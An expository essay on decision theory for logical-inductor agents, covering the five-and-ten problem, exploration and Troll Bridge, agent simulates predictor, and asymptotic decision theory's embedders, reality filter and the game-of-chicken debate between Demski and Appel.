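A suggestion from 2026 is that the agent in Garrabrant's example makes no error. On this view, the order of an inductor's traders gives it built-in preferences, with no need for a separate utility function. An agent that takes the $5 every day strongly prefers the $5, and a utility function that ranks the $10 higher is a bad description of it. Anyone who wants an agent that takes the $10 can reorder the traders.

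This has some appeal as a description of behaviour. The agent is perfectly consistent, and an observer who saw only its choices could predict them by assuming that it liked $5 bills. The order of the traders is also arbitrary, much as tastes are.

However, the agent takes the $5 because of a false estimate. The market's estimate of the payoff from taking the $10 is about 0, when the actual payoff would be 1. Someone who really preferred $5 bills would keep taking them after learning what a $10 bill was worth, but this agent switches once it has seen the result of exploration often enough. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (2018) considers an idealised follower of EDT whose estimates are perfect for any act with a positive probability. It calls this agent's taking the $5 "extremely unstable", because giving the $10 any probability at all corrects the estimate. An inductor's estimate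 is corrected in the same direction, but only through real trials.

Under the 2026 proposal, a preference can lose influence if it leads to wrong predictions, since a better trader would then gain wealth. In the five-and-ten problem this can't happen without exploration, because the false bets lapse before anyone can test them. Reordering the traders would help little, because the designer would need to know in advance which traders were right about every untried act, which the agent was supposed to learn for itself. The proposal may help predict what an agent built on an inductor will do, but for a designer who wants the agent to maximise U_t, the result is still an error.

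### What a rare act can't show

Even when exploration corrects the estimates, it can be dangerous. Garrabrant's first objection is that an agent making many different decisions could cause a disaster by taking a bad act with probability ε. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) adds that if some acts do irreversible damage, an agent that keeps exploring forever is certain to take one. The usual setting for these agents gives each day its own separate payoff, so it cannot represent irreversible damage or the usual reason for exploring. A gambler tries an unfamiliar slot machine because the information may help her win more later, but an agent that cares only about U_t gets no such benefit on the day it explores.

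One reply is that the agent can learn mostly from simpler versions of itself. The program that chooses on day t differs from those that chose earlier, and Benson-Tilsen's *Index of some decision theory posts* lists a proposal to train inductors on what happened to similar earlier agents. An agent that faces a problem only once could then benefit from the earlier agents' experiments. But this would not reduce how often the agents explore, as the discussion of *Musings on Exploration* shows.

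Estimates for rare acts are also less reliable. A conditional estimate is a ratio with the probability of the act as its denominator, so a small error in the numerator has a larger effect when the act is unlikely. An error of 0.001 in the numerator changes the estimate by 0.002 if the act has a probability of 0.5, and by 0.1 if it has a probability of 0.01.

Garrabrant considers another problem more serious. An agent that explores can take an act either because it expects the best result or because the exploration rule applies. The two cases may differ in how long the agent thinks and, more importantly, in how well others can predict the act. *Predictable Exploration* (2017) explains that an agent learns by exploring only what happens when it takes an act unpredictably. In a problem with a predictor, the agent needs to know what happens when it takes the act predictably.

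The Troll Bridge problem exploits this difference. An agent can stay on its side of a river for a payoff of 0.5 or cross a bridge for a payoff of 1, but if it crosses because of its exploration rule, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. If the agent starts with a low estimate for crossing, it crosses only when exploring, so every crossing it observes ends in an explosion. Its experience seems to confirm the low estimate, although a deliberate crossing would be safe. *Musings on Exploration* argues that the problem is unfair because it targets the experiments by which an agent learns what its acts cause. That objection seems reasonable for Troll Bridge, but exploring and choosing can also lead to different results in problems where nobody is trying to punish experiments.

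Garrabrant's example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar computing power that tries to imitate the agent. Suppose both start by cooperating, so each gets 2 under the payoffs given earlier. When the agent explores by defecting, the opponent can't predict it and still cooperates, so the agent gets 3. The agent learns that defecting gives a higher payoff and does it more often. The opponent starts to predict this and defects too. Now the agent gets 1 on ordinary days and 0 when it explores by cooperating. Because defecting yields 1 more than cooperating each day, the agent never learns that its shift to defecting reduced its payoff from 2 to 1.

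### Agent simulates predictor

The clearest case of this failure is agent simulates predictor (ASP), a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. The user cousin_it posted it on the forum LessWrong in about 2010, and LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page lists that post with later work. The agent can run the predictor's program to learn the prediction before it chooses. Knowing the prediction tempts the agent to take both boxes, and a competent predictor expects that.

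Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, describes how to set this up with logical inductors. The agent uses the prices of day t, while the predictor has time to compute only those of some earlier day. A simpler version uses the market's price on day t as the prediction. Act 1 corresponds to taking only the opaque box and act 2 to taking both. In dollars, the payoff is

U_t = 1,000 · [A_t = 2] + 1,000,000 · P_t(A_t = 1)

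where the square brackets stand for 1 if the agent takes act 2 and 0 if it takes act 1. Dividing by 1,001,000 would put the payoff between 0 and 1. If the agent takes act 1 every day, the market learns to expect it, the price approaches 1, and the agent gets about $1,000,000 a day. If it takes act 2 every day, the price approaches 0 and it gets about $1,000.

Suppose the agent explores on one day in a hundred and starts out well, taking act 1 on all other days. The intermediate prices in this table are only illustrative.

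| Stage | Agent's usual act | Price of "takes act 1" | Payoff of act 1 | Payoff of act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Act 1 | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Just after the switch | Act 2 | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Market adjusting | Act 2 | 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| End | Act 2 | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

At first, the price is 0.99 every day, including exploration days, because the market can't predict which days those will be. The agent gets $990,000 by taking act 1 on an ordinary day and $991,000 by taking act 2 on an exploration day. Because of the extra $1,000, traders raise the estimate for act 2 above the estimate for act 1, and the agent switches to act 2.

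At first the switch seems to work, because traders still expect act 1 and the agent gets $991,000 on most days. Then traders learn that the agent usually takes act 2. The price of act 1 falls, and the agent's income falls with it. But whenever the agent explores by taking act 1, it gets $1,000 less than act 2 would have paid at that day's price, so it never has a reason to switch back. At this rate of exploration, it ends with about $11,000 a day. If exploration fades to zero, the price of act 1 does too, and the agent ends with about $1,000 a day.

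The agent's records show that it was much richer when it mostly took act 1, which hints at what went wrong. This doesn't lead the inductor to favor act 1 today, because it already has today's price. Given that price, the prediction is worth the same amount of money whichever act the agent takes, so the acts differ only by the $1,000 for act 2. An agent designed to follow EDT therefore reasons the way a CDT agent does in Newcomb's problem.

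The failure in ASP depends on the predictor being unable to foresee when the agent will explore. If the predictor could foresee this, it would pay the $1,000,000 on days when the agent explored by taking act 1. On days when the agent explored by taking act 2, the agent would get only $1,000. The agent would then learn from exploration to take act 1.

Without exploration, the agent might do well in ASP by luck. If a rich trader held the estimate for act 2 near zero, the agent would take act 1 every day, the bets about act 2 would lapse, and the agent would get about $1,000,000 a day. The same manipulation makes the agent choose badly in the five-and-ten problem. Exploration corrects the false estimate in both problems, but in ASP, learning the correct estimate makes the agent lose almost all of its income.

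A similar result holds in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error how much its acts are worth. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) prove that in Newcomb-like problems, agents that learn such values can converge only to a "ratifiable" policy, meaning one that chooses only acts that are optimal given that the agent follows that policy. In ASP, always taking act 1 is not ratifiable, because if the market assigns probability 1 to act 1, act 2 would pay $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. Always taking act 2 is ratifiable, since it pays $1,000 when act 1 would pay nothing.

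*Predictable Exploration* identifies two difficulties with trying to fix the agent by making its exploration predictable, so that the predictor could respond to it. First, if the agent's own inductor can foresee the exploration, it again gives the other acts a probability near zero, and their conditional estimates become unreliable. Second, in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent that can foresee cooperation may exploit it, so the agent would probably still learn to defect.

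Exploring single acts also doesn't address Garrabrant's second obstacle, that an agent may do better by ignoring something it has calculated. ADT approaches ASP differently, by estimating what a whole strategy, such as "always take act 1", would earn if the strategy replaced the agent in a model of the problem. The prediction therefore changes with the act.

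## Asymptotic decision theory: the 2016 idea and its 2018 restatement

In the discussion under *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, one of ADT's inventors dates the theory to late 2016 and its predecessor to early that year. Later posts quote parts of the original paper and describe its conditions. The fullest is the *Improved Writeup*, which Alex Appel published in September 2018 under the username Diffractor. Appel gave the theory new definitions and acknowledged that they differ substantially from the 2016 ones.

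In both versions, the agent asks its inductor what payoff a particular function would return for a particular strategy, rather than what payoff to expect given that the agent takes a certain act. The inductor can learn what the function would return even if the agent never uses the strategy.

### SADT and DDT

*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* divides the theory into two algorithms, SADT and DDT. SADT starts with one embedder F and a list of strategies. It estimates each strategy's payoff in F and copies the strategy with the highest estimate. DDT chooses the embedder that SADT uses. It takes a list of embedders, keeps those that could be equivalent to the agent's real problem, and picks the one with the highest attainable payoff.

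In the five-and-ten problem, a correct embedder F returns 0.5 for the strategy "always take the $5" and 1 for "always take the $10". A rich trader can still bet that the $10 pays nothing, but the bet is now about what F returns for "always take the $10". Running F shows that it returns 1, and the deductive process eventually outputs this result. Because the bet doesn't lapse, the trader then loses money even if the agent has taken the $5 every day.

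Appel says the agent doesn't need forced exploration because an inductor can't underestimate a strategy's payoff in an embedder forever. A program can run the embedder to compute the strategy's payoff or, if the payoff depends on chance, run it many times and estimate the average.

The agent still has to find out which embedder describes its real situation, and DDT's optimism helps it do so. The agent favours the embedder with the highest attainable payoff, so its mistakes tend to be ones that it can correct from experience. If that embedder overrates a strategy, the agent tries the strategy and gets disappointing payoffs, which are evidence against the embedder. If the agent instead trusted an embedder that underrated a strategy, it would avoid the strategy and never discover the mistake.

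### The 2018 definitions

In Appel's version, an agent is a program that turns each day's market prices into an act. The strategies on the list and ADT itself are all agents. They all use the same inductor, so each agent a has one definite act a_t on day t. The strategies have to be computable because another agent must be able to copy them.

An agent can still behave unpredictably by basing its act on a sentence about the market's own prices, as the exploration rule did, or by consulting a random number generator in its surroundings as one of its acts. In the 2016 paper, agents instead output probabilities over acts. Appel disliked this because it assumes an agent can randomise perfectly, whereas a real random number generator is part of the world and may be correlated with other things in it.

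An embedder F is a sequence of functions F_1, F_2, F_3, …, one for each day. F_t takes an act and returns a payoff between 0 and 1, and it may use random bits. A program must be able to approximate the probability of each payoff. Since the function takes only the act as input, two strategies that choose the same act on the same day have the same payoff probabilities, however they chose it.

The argmax agent for F, written am_F, does the work of SADT. On day t it copies the act of whichever strategy a on the list has the highest

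E_t[F_t(a_t)]

The true utility U_t is the payoff the agent really gets. The inductor must have "fast feedback", meaning the deductive process publishes an interval containing U_t on day t + 1. Appel uses an interval because the exact payoff may have arbitrarily many digits, which would make it hard for traders to use.

ADT takes four inputs: the inductor, a finite list of strategies, a finite list of embedders, and a sequence of positive tolerances δ_1, δ_2, … that shrinks to zero. On day t it proceeds as follows.

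1. For each embedder F, it compares what F would pay ADT itself with what ADT can expect to get in reality. The gap is g_t(F) = |E_t[F_t(ADT_t)] − E_t[U_t]|.
2. It turns the gap into a score, max(0, 1 − g_t(F)/δ_t). The score is 1 if the two estimates match exactly, and it falls steadily to 0 as the gap grows to δ_t. This is the reality filter.
3. It multiplies the score by E_t[F_t(am_F)], the payoff that the argmax agent for F can expect if F is right. The product is F's rating.
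4. It takes the embedder with the highest rating and does what the argmax agent for that embedder does.

The first step requires ADT to refer to its own program before it has finished running. A standard technique lets a program contain a description of itself, so "the act that ADT takes on day t" is well defined, and the inductor can estimate the value F would assign to it.

The filter compares two estimates, so past payoffs affect it only indirectly, by changing the inductor's forecast of U_t. It also tests an embedder only on what the agent is likely to do, so an embedder can be badly wrong about every other strategy and still get a perfect score.

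### Why the true embedder passes the filter

Suppose that F is the true embedder, so that the agent's payoff each day comes from running F_t on its act with fresh random bits. Appel proves that the two estimates in the filter then converge:

E_t[F_t(ADT_t)] ≈ E_t[U_t]

The proof assumes that the two estimates don't converge to each other and shows how a trader could then make unlimited money. Suppose the estimate on the left is higher by at least ε on infinitely many days. On those days, a trader can sell shares that pay F_t(ADT_t) and buy shares that pay U_t, gaining at least ε per share from the difference in price. If the estimate on the right is higher, the trader does the reverse.

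A single trade of this kind is risky because one day's payoff can be far from F's average by chance. The trader therefore splits each share into small pieces and trades one piece on each suitable day. Suppose ε is 0.1, each payoff is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the trader spreads one share over 1,000 days. It gains 0.1 from the prices, while chance typically changes the result by only about 0.016.

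The trader repeats this with one share after another. By the law of large numbers, with probability 1, luck accounts for less than ε/2 on every share after some point. Each of those shares earns at least ε/2, so the trader exploits the market. An inductor cannot be exploited, so the estimates must converge. With fast feedback, the market can evaluate bets on U_t soon after the trader makes them.

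This theorem implies that the gap shrinks to zero, but this doesn't guarantee that the true embedder passes the filter, which compares the gap with a tolerance that is also shrinking. If the gap were 1/√t and the tolerance 1/t, the gap on day 10,000 would be 0.01 and the tolerance 0.0001. The true embedder would then have a score of zero, as it would have had almost from the start.

Whoever sets the tolerances therefore needs to know how fast the gap shrinks. In *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, a follow-up from October 2018, Appel reports that the argument fails when one tries to prove any particular rate, and that the true rate might be uncomputably slow. If the gap does go to zero, a suitable sequence of tolerances exists, because some sequence always shrinks more slowly. But nobody has shown how to find one in advance.

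### Four days with a misleading embedder

A small example shows how the filter and the optimism work together. An agent presses a blue button or a red button every day. Blue gives a reward of 0.6 and red gives 0.3. The agent has two strategies, "always blue" and "always red", and two embedders, F and G. F is correct about both buttons, while G is correct about blue but predicts 0.9 for red.

| Day | Price of "presses red" | F's payoff for the agent | G's payoff for the agent | Forecast of U_t | Tolerance | F's rating | G's rating | Act and real payoff |
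|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.75 | Red, 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0 | Blue, 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.38 | Blue, 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.71 | Red, 0.3 |

The prices and tolerances are illustrative, and the other numbers follow from them. On day 1 the inductor estimates that pressing red really yields 0.8. It gives each button a probability of one half, so its forecast of U_t is 0.70. G's payoff for the agent is 0.75, which is 0.05 from the forecast. G's score is therefore 1 − 0.05/0.30 = 0.83, and since "always red" would earn 0.9 in G, G's rating is 0.75. F has a gap of 0.25 and a score of 0.17. The best strategy in F earns 0.6, so F's rating is 0.10. The agent uses G and presses red.

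The agent gets 0.3, and the inductor lowers its estimate for red to 0.4. On day 2 red's market price is 0.9, so G's payoff for the agent is far above the forecast. G fails the filter, and the agent uses F and presses blue. It does the same on day 3.

But one bad result doesn't exclude an embedder permanently, and on day 4 the agent goes back to red. The market now gives red only a 10% chance, and F and G agree about blue, so G's mistake about red has little effect and G passes the filter again. Its high prediction for red then gives it a higher rating than F.

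This is why the tolerance has to shrink. Suppose the inductor has learned that red pays 0.3, and let q be the price of "presses red". F then has no gap and a rating of 0.6. G has a gap of 0.6q, so its rating is

0.9 · (1 − 0.6q/δ_t)

The two ratings are equal when q = 5δ_t/9. If the price is lower, the agent uses G and presses red, and if it is higher, the agent uses F and presses blue. Much as the price of L_t settled near 80 cents, this price therefore settles near 5δ_t/9, and the agent presses red about that often.

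With a tolerance of 0.09, the agent presses red on about 5% of days. It loses 0.3 on each of those days, an average of 0.015 a day overall. This average loss would persist if the tolerance stayed at 0.09, but it goes to zero if the tolerance does, so the agent's regret relative to "always blue" is then sublinear.

These returns to red resemble exploration, but the agent has no rule requiring it to try every act occasionally. It goes back to red only because an embedder on its list predicts a higher payoff for red than the agent can get from blue. If G predicted 0.5 for red, the agent would have no reason to press red once it could forecast its payoffs accurately.

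### Agent simulates predictor

ASP is the clearest case where this way of choosing improves on forced exploration. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* calls ASP and a group of related problems the theory's main success. The payoff is again $1,000 for act 2, plus $1,000,000 times the market's price for act 1.

According to Appel, the correct embedder F puts a strategy into the whole problem, including the part that makes the prediction. If the strategy is "always take act 1", the predictor in F predicts act 1 and the payoff is $1,000,000. If the strategy is "always take act 2", it predicts act 2 and the payoff is $1,000. ADT then arrives at act 1 in four steps.

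1. The inductor learns these two payoffs. They are facts about F, so the agent doesn't have to try either act.
2. The argmax agent for F copies "always take act 1". The inductor learns this too, and its estimate of what am_F earns in F approaches $1,000,000.
3. F passes the reality filter. If p is the price of "the agent takes act 1", F's expected payoff for the agent is p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000. The expected real payoff is the same sum, since the agent gets p × $1,000,000 from the prediction and has a probability of 1 − p of getting the extra $1,000.
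4. If no other embedder has a higher rating, the agent uses F and takes act 1. The price p rises towards 1, and the agent's real payoff rises towards $1,000,000 a day.

*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* explains that ADT avoids the earlier agent's mistake because it expects to get whatever another agent would get with the strategy it copies. Changing to "always take act 2" looks bad to ADT, since the predictor would not give the money to an agent that did that.

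The argument depends on which embedders are on the list. Appel says only that the agent will converge to taking act 1 if it learns to use the true embedder. If F isn't on the list, the theory gives no way to construct it. Including F may not be enough either, because another embedder can agree with F about the agent itself.

Suppose the list also contains an embedder G that holds the prediction fixed at the real price p while it changes the act. In dollars,

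G_t(a) = 1,000 · [a = 2] + 1,000,000 · p

G returns exactly what the agent gets when given the agent's own act, so it always passes the filter. G's argmax agent takes act 2, which has an expected payoff of $1,000,000p + $1,000. F's best payoff is $1,000,000, so the agent uses F when p is below 0.999 and G when p is above 0.999.

The price settles near 0.999. The agent takes act 1 on about 99.9% of days and averages about $999,001, which is a small loss, but the size of the loss depends on the extra payment for act 2. If that payment were $500,000, the price would settle near 0.5 and the agent would average $750,000 instead of the $1,000,000 it could have had. Experience can't exclude G, because G's predictions about the agent are never wrong.

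According to Demski, researchers had hoped that ADT would solve ASP without making serious mistakes in games between agents. ADT works in ASP if its designer supplies an embedder in which the prediction responds to the strategy and leaves out embedders like G. To choose embedders this way, the designer must already have settled much of what philosophers dispute about Newcomb's problem, at least for this predictor.

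### The conditions of the 2016 version

The original paper covered far fewer problems. As Appel describes it, its guarantee of good behaviour required the following:

- Every embedder had to be continuous. If two agents' probabilities for each act were expected to be close together on a given day, their payoffs in the embedder had to be expected to be close together too.
- Every strategy on the list had to converge to a single set of probabilities over acts.
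- Every embedder had to converge to a single payoff when given an agent that converged.
- SADT had to use a smoothed version of argmax.

The version of ASP in which the money is proportional to the prediction satisfies the first condition, because a strategy that takes act 1 with a slightly higher probability gets slightly more money. Demski also mentions a predictor with a cutoff, which fills the box only if it gives act 1 a probability of at least 95%. A strategy at 94.9% would get almost nothing and one at 95.1% would get the million, so this version would be outside the guarantee.

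The two convergence requirements exclude even simpler problems. Suppose an agent has to predict a sequence of bits, such as 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, and gets a payoff of 1 for each correct prediction. A strategy that predicts the sequence correctly keeps changing its prediction, so it never converges. The strategy "always say 0" does converge, but its payoff keeps switching between 1 and 0. Appel concludes that the guarantee does not cover most games one could define.

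An ordinary argmax copies only the strategy with the highest estimate, so a tiny change in two estimates can switch the agent from one act to another. The paper's smoothed argmax changes gradually and mixes strategies whose estimates are very close. If two strategies have the same value in the limit, it mixes them equally. If one strategy is clearly better than the others, it eventually gives the others no weight.

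The paper used these conditions in a theorem that the argmax agent dominates every strategy on its list, although Appel later found an error in the proof. The theorem concerned the agent's behavior as a small parameter in its definition goes to zero. One of the theory's inventors pointed out that this limit may not be computable. If it isn't, an embedder can't contain an exact copy of the limiting agent, which rules out some problems designed to punish it.

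The 2018 version drops these conditions and uses an ordinary argmax. It can describe the bit sequence because F_t can change from day to day, and a strategy can change with it. But Appel had no proof that ADT does well on this wider class of problems, so the restatement lost the guarantee that had motivated the theory. The original proof of that guarantee was also faulty.

### Why the list of embedders has to be finite

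Optimism works only if the agent eventually runs out of embedders that are too optimistic. Appel illustrates this with a button that may dispense a reward or give an electric shock. The first embedder predicts a reward from every press. The second predicts one shock and then rewards forever, the third predicts two shocks and then rewards forever, and so on without end. Another embedder correctly predicts a shock from every press.

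Suppose a reward is worth 1, a shock 0, and leaving the button alone 0.5. Ten shocks rule out the embedders that predicted fewer than ten, but the one that predicted exactly ten is still consistent with the agent's experience. It predicts a reward from the next press, so the agent presses again. After the eleventh shock, the same is true of the embedder that predicted exactly eleven. An agent that always acts on the most optimistic embedder consistent with its experience keeps pressing, and each day it gets 0.5 less than it would by leaving the button alone.

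The example is most convincing against an agent that drops an embedder only after it has made a wrong prediction. ADT's filter uses the inductor's forecast, and an inductor that has seen a thousand shocks should predict another. An embedder that predicts a reward from the next press might therefore fail the filter before the agent acts on that prediction, which may make the problem less severe. Nobody has proved that the filter works on an infinite list.

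A commenter on Appel's post suggested borrowing from methods for gamblers who have infinitely many slot machines to choose from, and penalising more complex embedders. Suppose the agent subtracts 0.1 from an embedder's predicted payoff for every shock the embedder predicts before the rewards begin. After five shocks, the next embedder that predicts rewards is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, no more than leaving the button alone, so the agent can stop pressing it. But if the button would start giving rewards after twenty shocks, the agent never finds out.

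Appel later considered a list that starts small and grows, eventually including any reasonably well-behaved computable embedder. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* explains why this is difficult, even with the stronger filters it introduces. The filter permits some error for each embedder, and these errors can add up. With 100 embedders and a tolerance of 0.01, they can total 1, which is the whole range of payoffs.

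The tolerance therefore has to shrink faster than the list grows, so if the agent adds one embedder a day, the tolerance must shrink faster than 1/t. But if it shrinks too fast, the true embedder fails the filter, and Appel didn't know where that threshold lies. That uncertainty limits how quickly the list can grow, and Appel considered it the largest obstacle to an unlimited list.

### One choice at a time

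Like the earlier agent, ADT treats each day's choice separately. Appel notes that the theory doesn't naturally handle sequences of choices, which an agent in a general environment has to make.

Suppose an agent can work or rest each day. Working gives a reward of 0.6 and resting gives 0.5, but working also reduces the next day's reward by 0.4, whatever the agent does then. An agent that always rests gets 0.5 a day, while one that always works gets 0.6 on the first day and 0.2 on every later day.

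An embedder that takes the past as given still favours working. After a day of rest, it predicts 0.6 for working and 0.5 for resting. After a day of work, it predicts 0.2 and 0.1. Working is better by 0.1 either way, so an agent with only this embedder always works and averages about 0.2. The embedder correctly predicts each act's payoff that day, but the lower payoff that working causes the next day doesn't affect the choice.

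A designer could avoid this by treating a whole month as one round, with each strategy choosing an act for every day in it. The agent would then compare monthly totals and learn that resting gives a higher one. This works if the consequences of each month's acts end with the month. It doesn't help an agent whose acts have effects that last indefinitely, because no round would contain both an act and all its consequences.

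## The objection of 2017: does the theory crash into itself in a game of chicken?

Researchers set ADT aside for a while because they believed that two copies of it would crash into each other in a game of chicken, according to *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*. The argument comes from *Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, which Abram Demski posted on 17 November 2017 (GreaterWrong, 2017). Demski worried that ADT might fail in chicken because of the same feature that lets it succeed in ASP.

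### A game that rewards whoever commits first

In chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each driver most wants to go straight while the other swerves, and the worst result is a crash. Demski's post gives no numbers, so this table uses the payoffs that Appel chose in 2018. It shows one driver's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

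| | The other driver swerves | The other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| She swerves | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| She goes straight | 1 | 0 |

She should go straight if she is more than 80% sure that the other driver will swerve, and swerve otherwise. If she locks her steering wheel in full view, so that she can only go straight, the other driver's best reply is to swerve, and she gets 1. This trick works for only one of them, because they crash if both lock their wheels.

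Demski asked what happens when both drivers are copies of ADT and play every day. Like the two identical programs in the prisoner's dilemma, they choose the same action whenever they have the same input. Unless they use separate random number generators, they either both swerve and get 0.8 each, or both go straight and get nothing.

### How each copy comes to go straight

Demski starts with SADT, the half of the theory that takes a single embedder as given. The embedder puts a strategy in the first car. The second driver is another SADT agent, whose embedder describes playing chicken against whatever strategy is in the first car. The first agent can copy "always swerve" or "always go straight".

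1. If "always straight" is in the first car, the second agent would get 0 by going straight and 0.8 by swerving. It learns to swerve, and "always straight" gets 1.
2. If "always swerve" is in the first car, the second agent learns to go straight, and "always swerve" gets 0.8.
3. The first agent therefore copies "always straight".
4. The real second driver is also an SADT agent and makes the same calculation from its own side. It goes straight too, and both get 0 every day.

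In effect, each agent treats itself as the one that moves first. The first two steps are correct, because an SADT agent would swerve for a driver that always goes straight. The error is in step 3, where the agent assumes it will get whatever "always straight" gets.

Demski accepts that chicken falls outside the conditions under which the original theory guaranteed a good result, but wants to know why the theory does badly there. One possible reason is that an SADT agent expects to match any other agent's results by copying its strategy, whereas the 2016 agent estimates what would happen if it took an action itself. SADT's method is clearly defined, but its answers may not fit reality.

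If this is the reason, any repair would probably stop ADT from solving ASP, where ADT takes only the opaque box because it expects to match other agents.

Demski doubted this diagnosis, however. SADT finds the best strategy for the embedder it has, so if the embedder misdescribes the game, the mistake is in the embedder or in how the agent came to use it.

### The copy, spoofer and delusion embedders

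A designer can describe the same game between two ADT agents in at least three ways:

- The copy embedder puts the input agent in both cars.
- The spoofer embedder puts the input agent in the first car. The second driver is an ADT agent that believes it is playing against the input agent. This is the embedder in the argument above.
- The delusion embedder also puts the input agent in the first car. The second driver is an ADT agent that believes it is playing against another ADT agent, whoever is really in the first car.

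Demski did not invent the name "delusion" and would have called that embedder "real". The post keeps the name because it is debatable whether the spoofer or the delusion embedder better represents the situation.

Suppose that the real agents have come to go straight every day. On Demski's account, the embedders then give these payoffs:

| Embedder | "Always swerve" | "Always straight" | ADT itself |
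|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Spoofer | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Delusion | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The reality filter uses only the last column, since it compares an embedder's payoff for the agent itself with the agent's real payoff. When the input is ADT, the copy embedder puts ADT in both cars. The spoofer's second driver believes it is facing the input agent, which is now ADT. The delusion embedder's second driver believes it is facing ADT, and in this case it is correct. All three embedders seem to reproduce the real game, so they all pass.

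DDT, the half of the theory that selects an embedder, then optimistically selects the one whose best strategy scores highest. This is the spoofer, where the best strategy gets 1, compared with 0.8 in the copy and delusion embedders. The agent therefore copies "always straight". More crashes would not help it tell the embedders apart, because ADT has played against ADT on every day of its experience.

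Demski holds that an agent using the copy or the delusion embedder would not crash into itself. This is clearly true of the copy embedder. With the delusion embedder, the agent would not crash every day, but it could still crash on some days. If it usually swerved, the second driver would usually swerve too, so going straight would look attractive. With the payoffs above, the market's price for "the agent swerves" would settle near 0.8, for the same reason that the price of L_t did. Both agents would then go straight on about one day in five and average 0.64.

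### Testing the embedder on a different input

Demski suspected DDT of causing the failure but was unsure which part of it to blame. Optimism might be a worse rule than it seems. Demski's main claim, though, is that the reality filter tests the wrong input. It checks what an embedder returns for ADT, while the agent uses the embedder to select some other strategy, such as "always straight". The post proposes to test the embedder on the policy that the agent finally selects. If π is the strategy that does best in F, the condition is roughly

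E_t[F_t(π_t)] ≈ E_t[U_t]

The spoofer fails this test because it assigns "always straight" a payoff of 1, when the agent really gets 0. Demski considers this overestimate the right reason to reject the spoofer. A commenter suggested also keeping the old test, thus requiring the embedder's payoff for π, its payoff for ADT and the real payoff to all agree. The commenter thought this was necessary for a reasonable account of what would happen if the agent chose differently, but was not sure it was sufficient.

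The new test works well for an agent that already swerves every day. The agent's real payoff is 0.8, which matches the payoff of the best strategy in the copy embedder, so that embedder passes. The spoofer fails because its best strategy gets 1. But if the agent goes straight every day, its real payoff is 0, while the best strategy in the copy embedder still gets 0.8. The copy embedder then fails along with the other two, leaving the agent with no model that would lead it to swerve. To avoid this, the test would have to use the payoff the agent would get after switching to π, which the embedders were supposed to supply.

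Demski also suspected that the change would turn ADT into something like the agent of 2016, which fails in ASP. The two earlier embedders for ASP, F and G, show how this could happen. The prediction responds to the strategy in F but not in G. Suppose the agent takes both boxes every day and gets $1,000. The best strategy in F gets $1,000,000, so F fails the new test. The best strategy in G is to take both boxes, which pays $1,000, so G passes and the agent keeps taking both boxes.

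If the agent instead takes only the opaque box every day, it gets $1,000,000. This matches F, while the best strategy in G gets $1,001,000, so G fails once the tolerance is small enough. The changed theory would therefore keep an agent in ASP doing whatever it already does. This differs from the failure of the 2016 agent, which drifts away from taking one box even if it starts that way, but the change still loses much of what made ADT attractive.

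Demski offered all this as a sketch in the post and admitted not having worked out much about the modified filter. Two weeks later, Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposed a different way to solve ASP "without getting game theory horribly wrong".

### Appel's reply of 2018

Appel concluded in the *Improved Writeup* that the argument about chicken was false, because it uses the name "ADT" for two different agents. The second driver in the spoofer has only one embedder, which describes the game against whatever is in the first car. The real agents, and the second driver in the delusion embedder, have all three embedders. An agent whose only embedder describes the game against "always straight" learns to swerve, but an agent with three embedders would not necessarily do the same.

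This affects whether the spoofer passes the filter. Appel derives a contradiction from the assumption that an agent with all three embedders ends up going straight every day.

1. The other driver is the same agent, so they crash every day. The inductor's forecast of U_t falls to 0.
2. The second driver in the spoofer has one embedder and swerves for anyone who goes straight. The spoofer therefore returns 1 for going straight.
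3. Going straight is what the agent does, so the spoofer also returns 1 for the agent itself. The gap between this and the forecast is 1, and the spoofer fails the filter.
4. The copy and delusion embedders remain. While the other driver goes straight, swerving is the best strategy in both. The agent swerves, which contradicts the assumption.

On this account, the spoofer's payoff for ADT in the earlier table should be 1, where Demski's argument has 0.

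The effect is easiest to calculate for an agent with only the copy and spoofer embedders. Let q be the market's price for "the agent goes straight", and suppose the inductor has learned all the payoffs. The copy embedder has no gap, so its rating is 0.8. The spoofer's payoff for the agent is q · 1 + (1 − q) · 0.8, while the real payoff is (1 − q) · 0.8, since both drivers crash whenever they go straight. The gap is q, and the spoofer's rating is

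1 − q/δ_t

The two ratings are equal when q = δ_t/5. If q is lower, the agent uses the spoofer and goes straight, and if q is higher, it uses the copy embedder and swerves. With a tolerance of 0.1, it would crash on about 2% of days. This proportion shrinks to zero with the tolerance, as the visits to the red button did, so the spoofer does not lower the average in the limit.

Appel's contradiction rules out an agent that ends up going straight every day, but it doesn't show that the agent settles on swerving. If both drivers swerved every day, the second driver in the delusion embedder would swerve too, and going straight there would yield 1. A month later, in *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, Appel used the delusion embedder to build a counterexample to a broader conjecture about ADT's performance.

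### An embedder that crashes can't expel

The first commenter on the *Improved Writeup* welcomed the reply and took the episode as a sign that researchers had not checked their arguments about decision theory rigorously enough. One of ADT's inventors then rechecked the argument and became more suspicious of it.

The inventor first had to restate the game, because an embedder may not be able to contain the 2016 theory's limiting agent as the second driver. In the restated game, both drivers use the same fixed value of the small parameter in ADT's definition, and the embedders contain that value.

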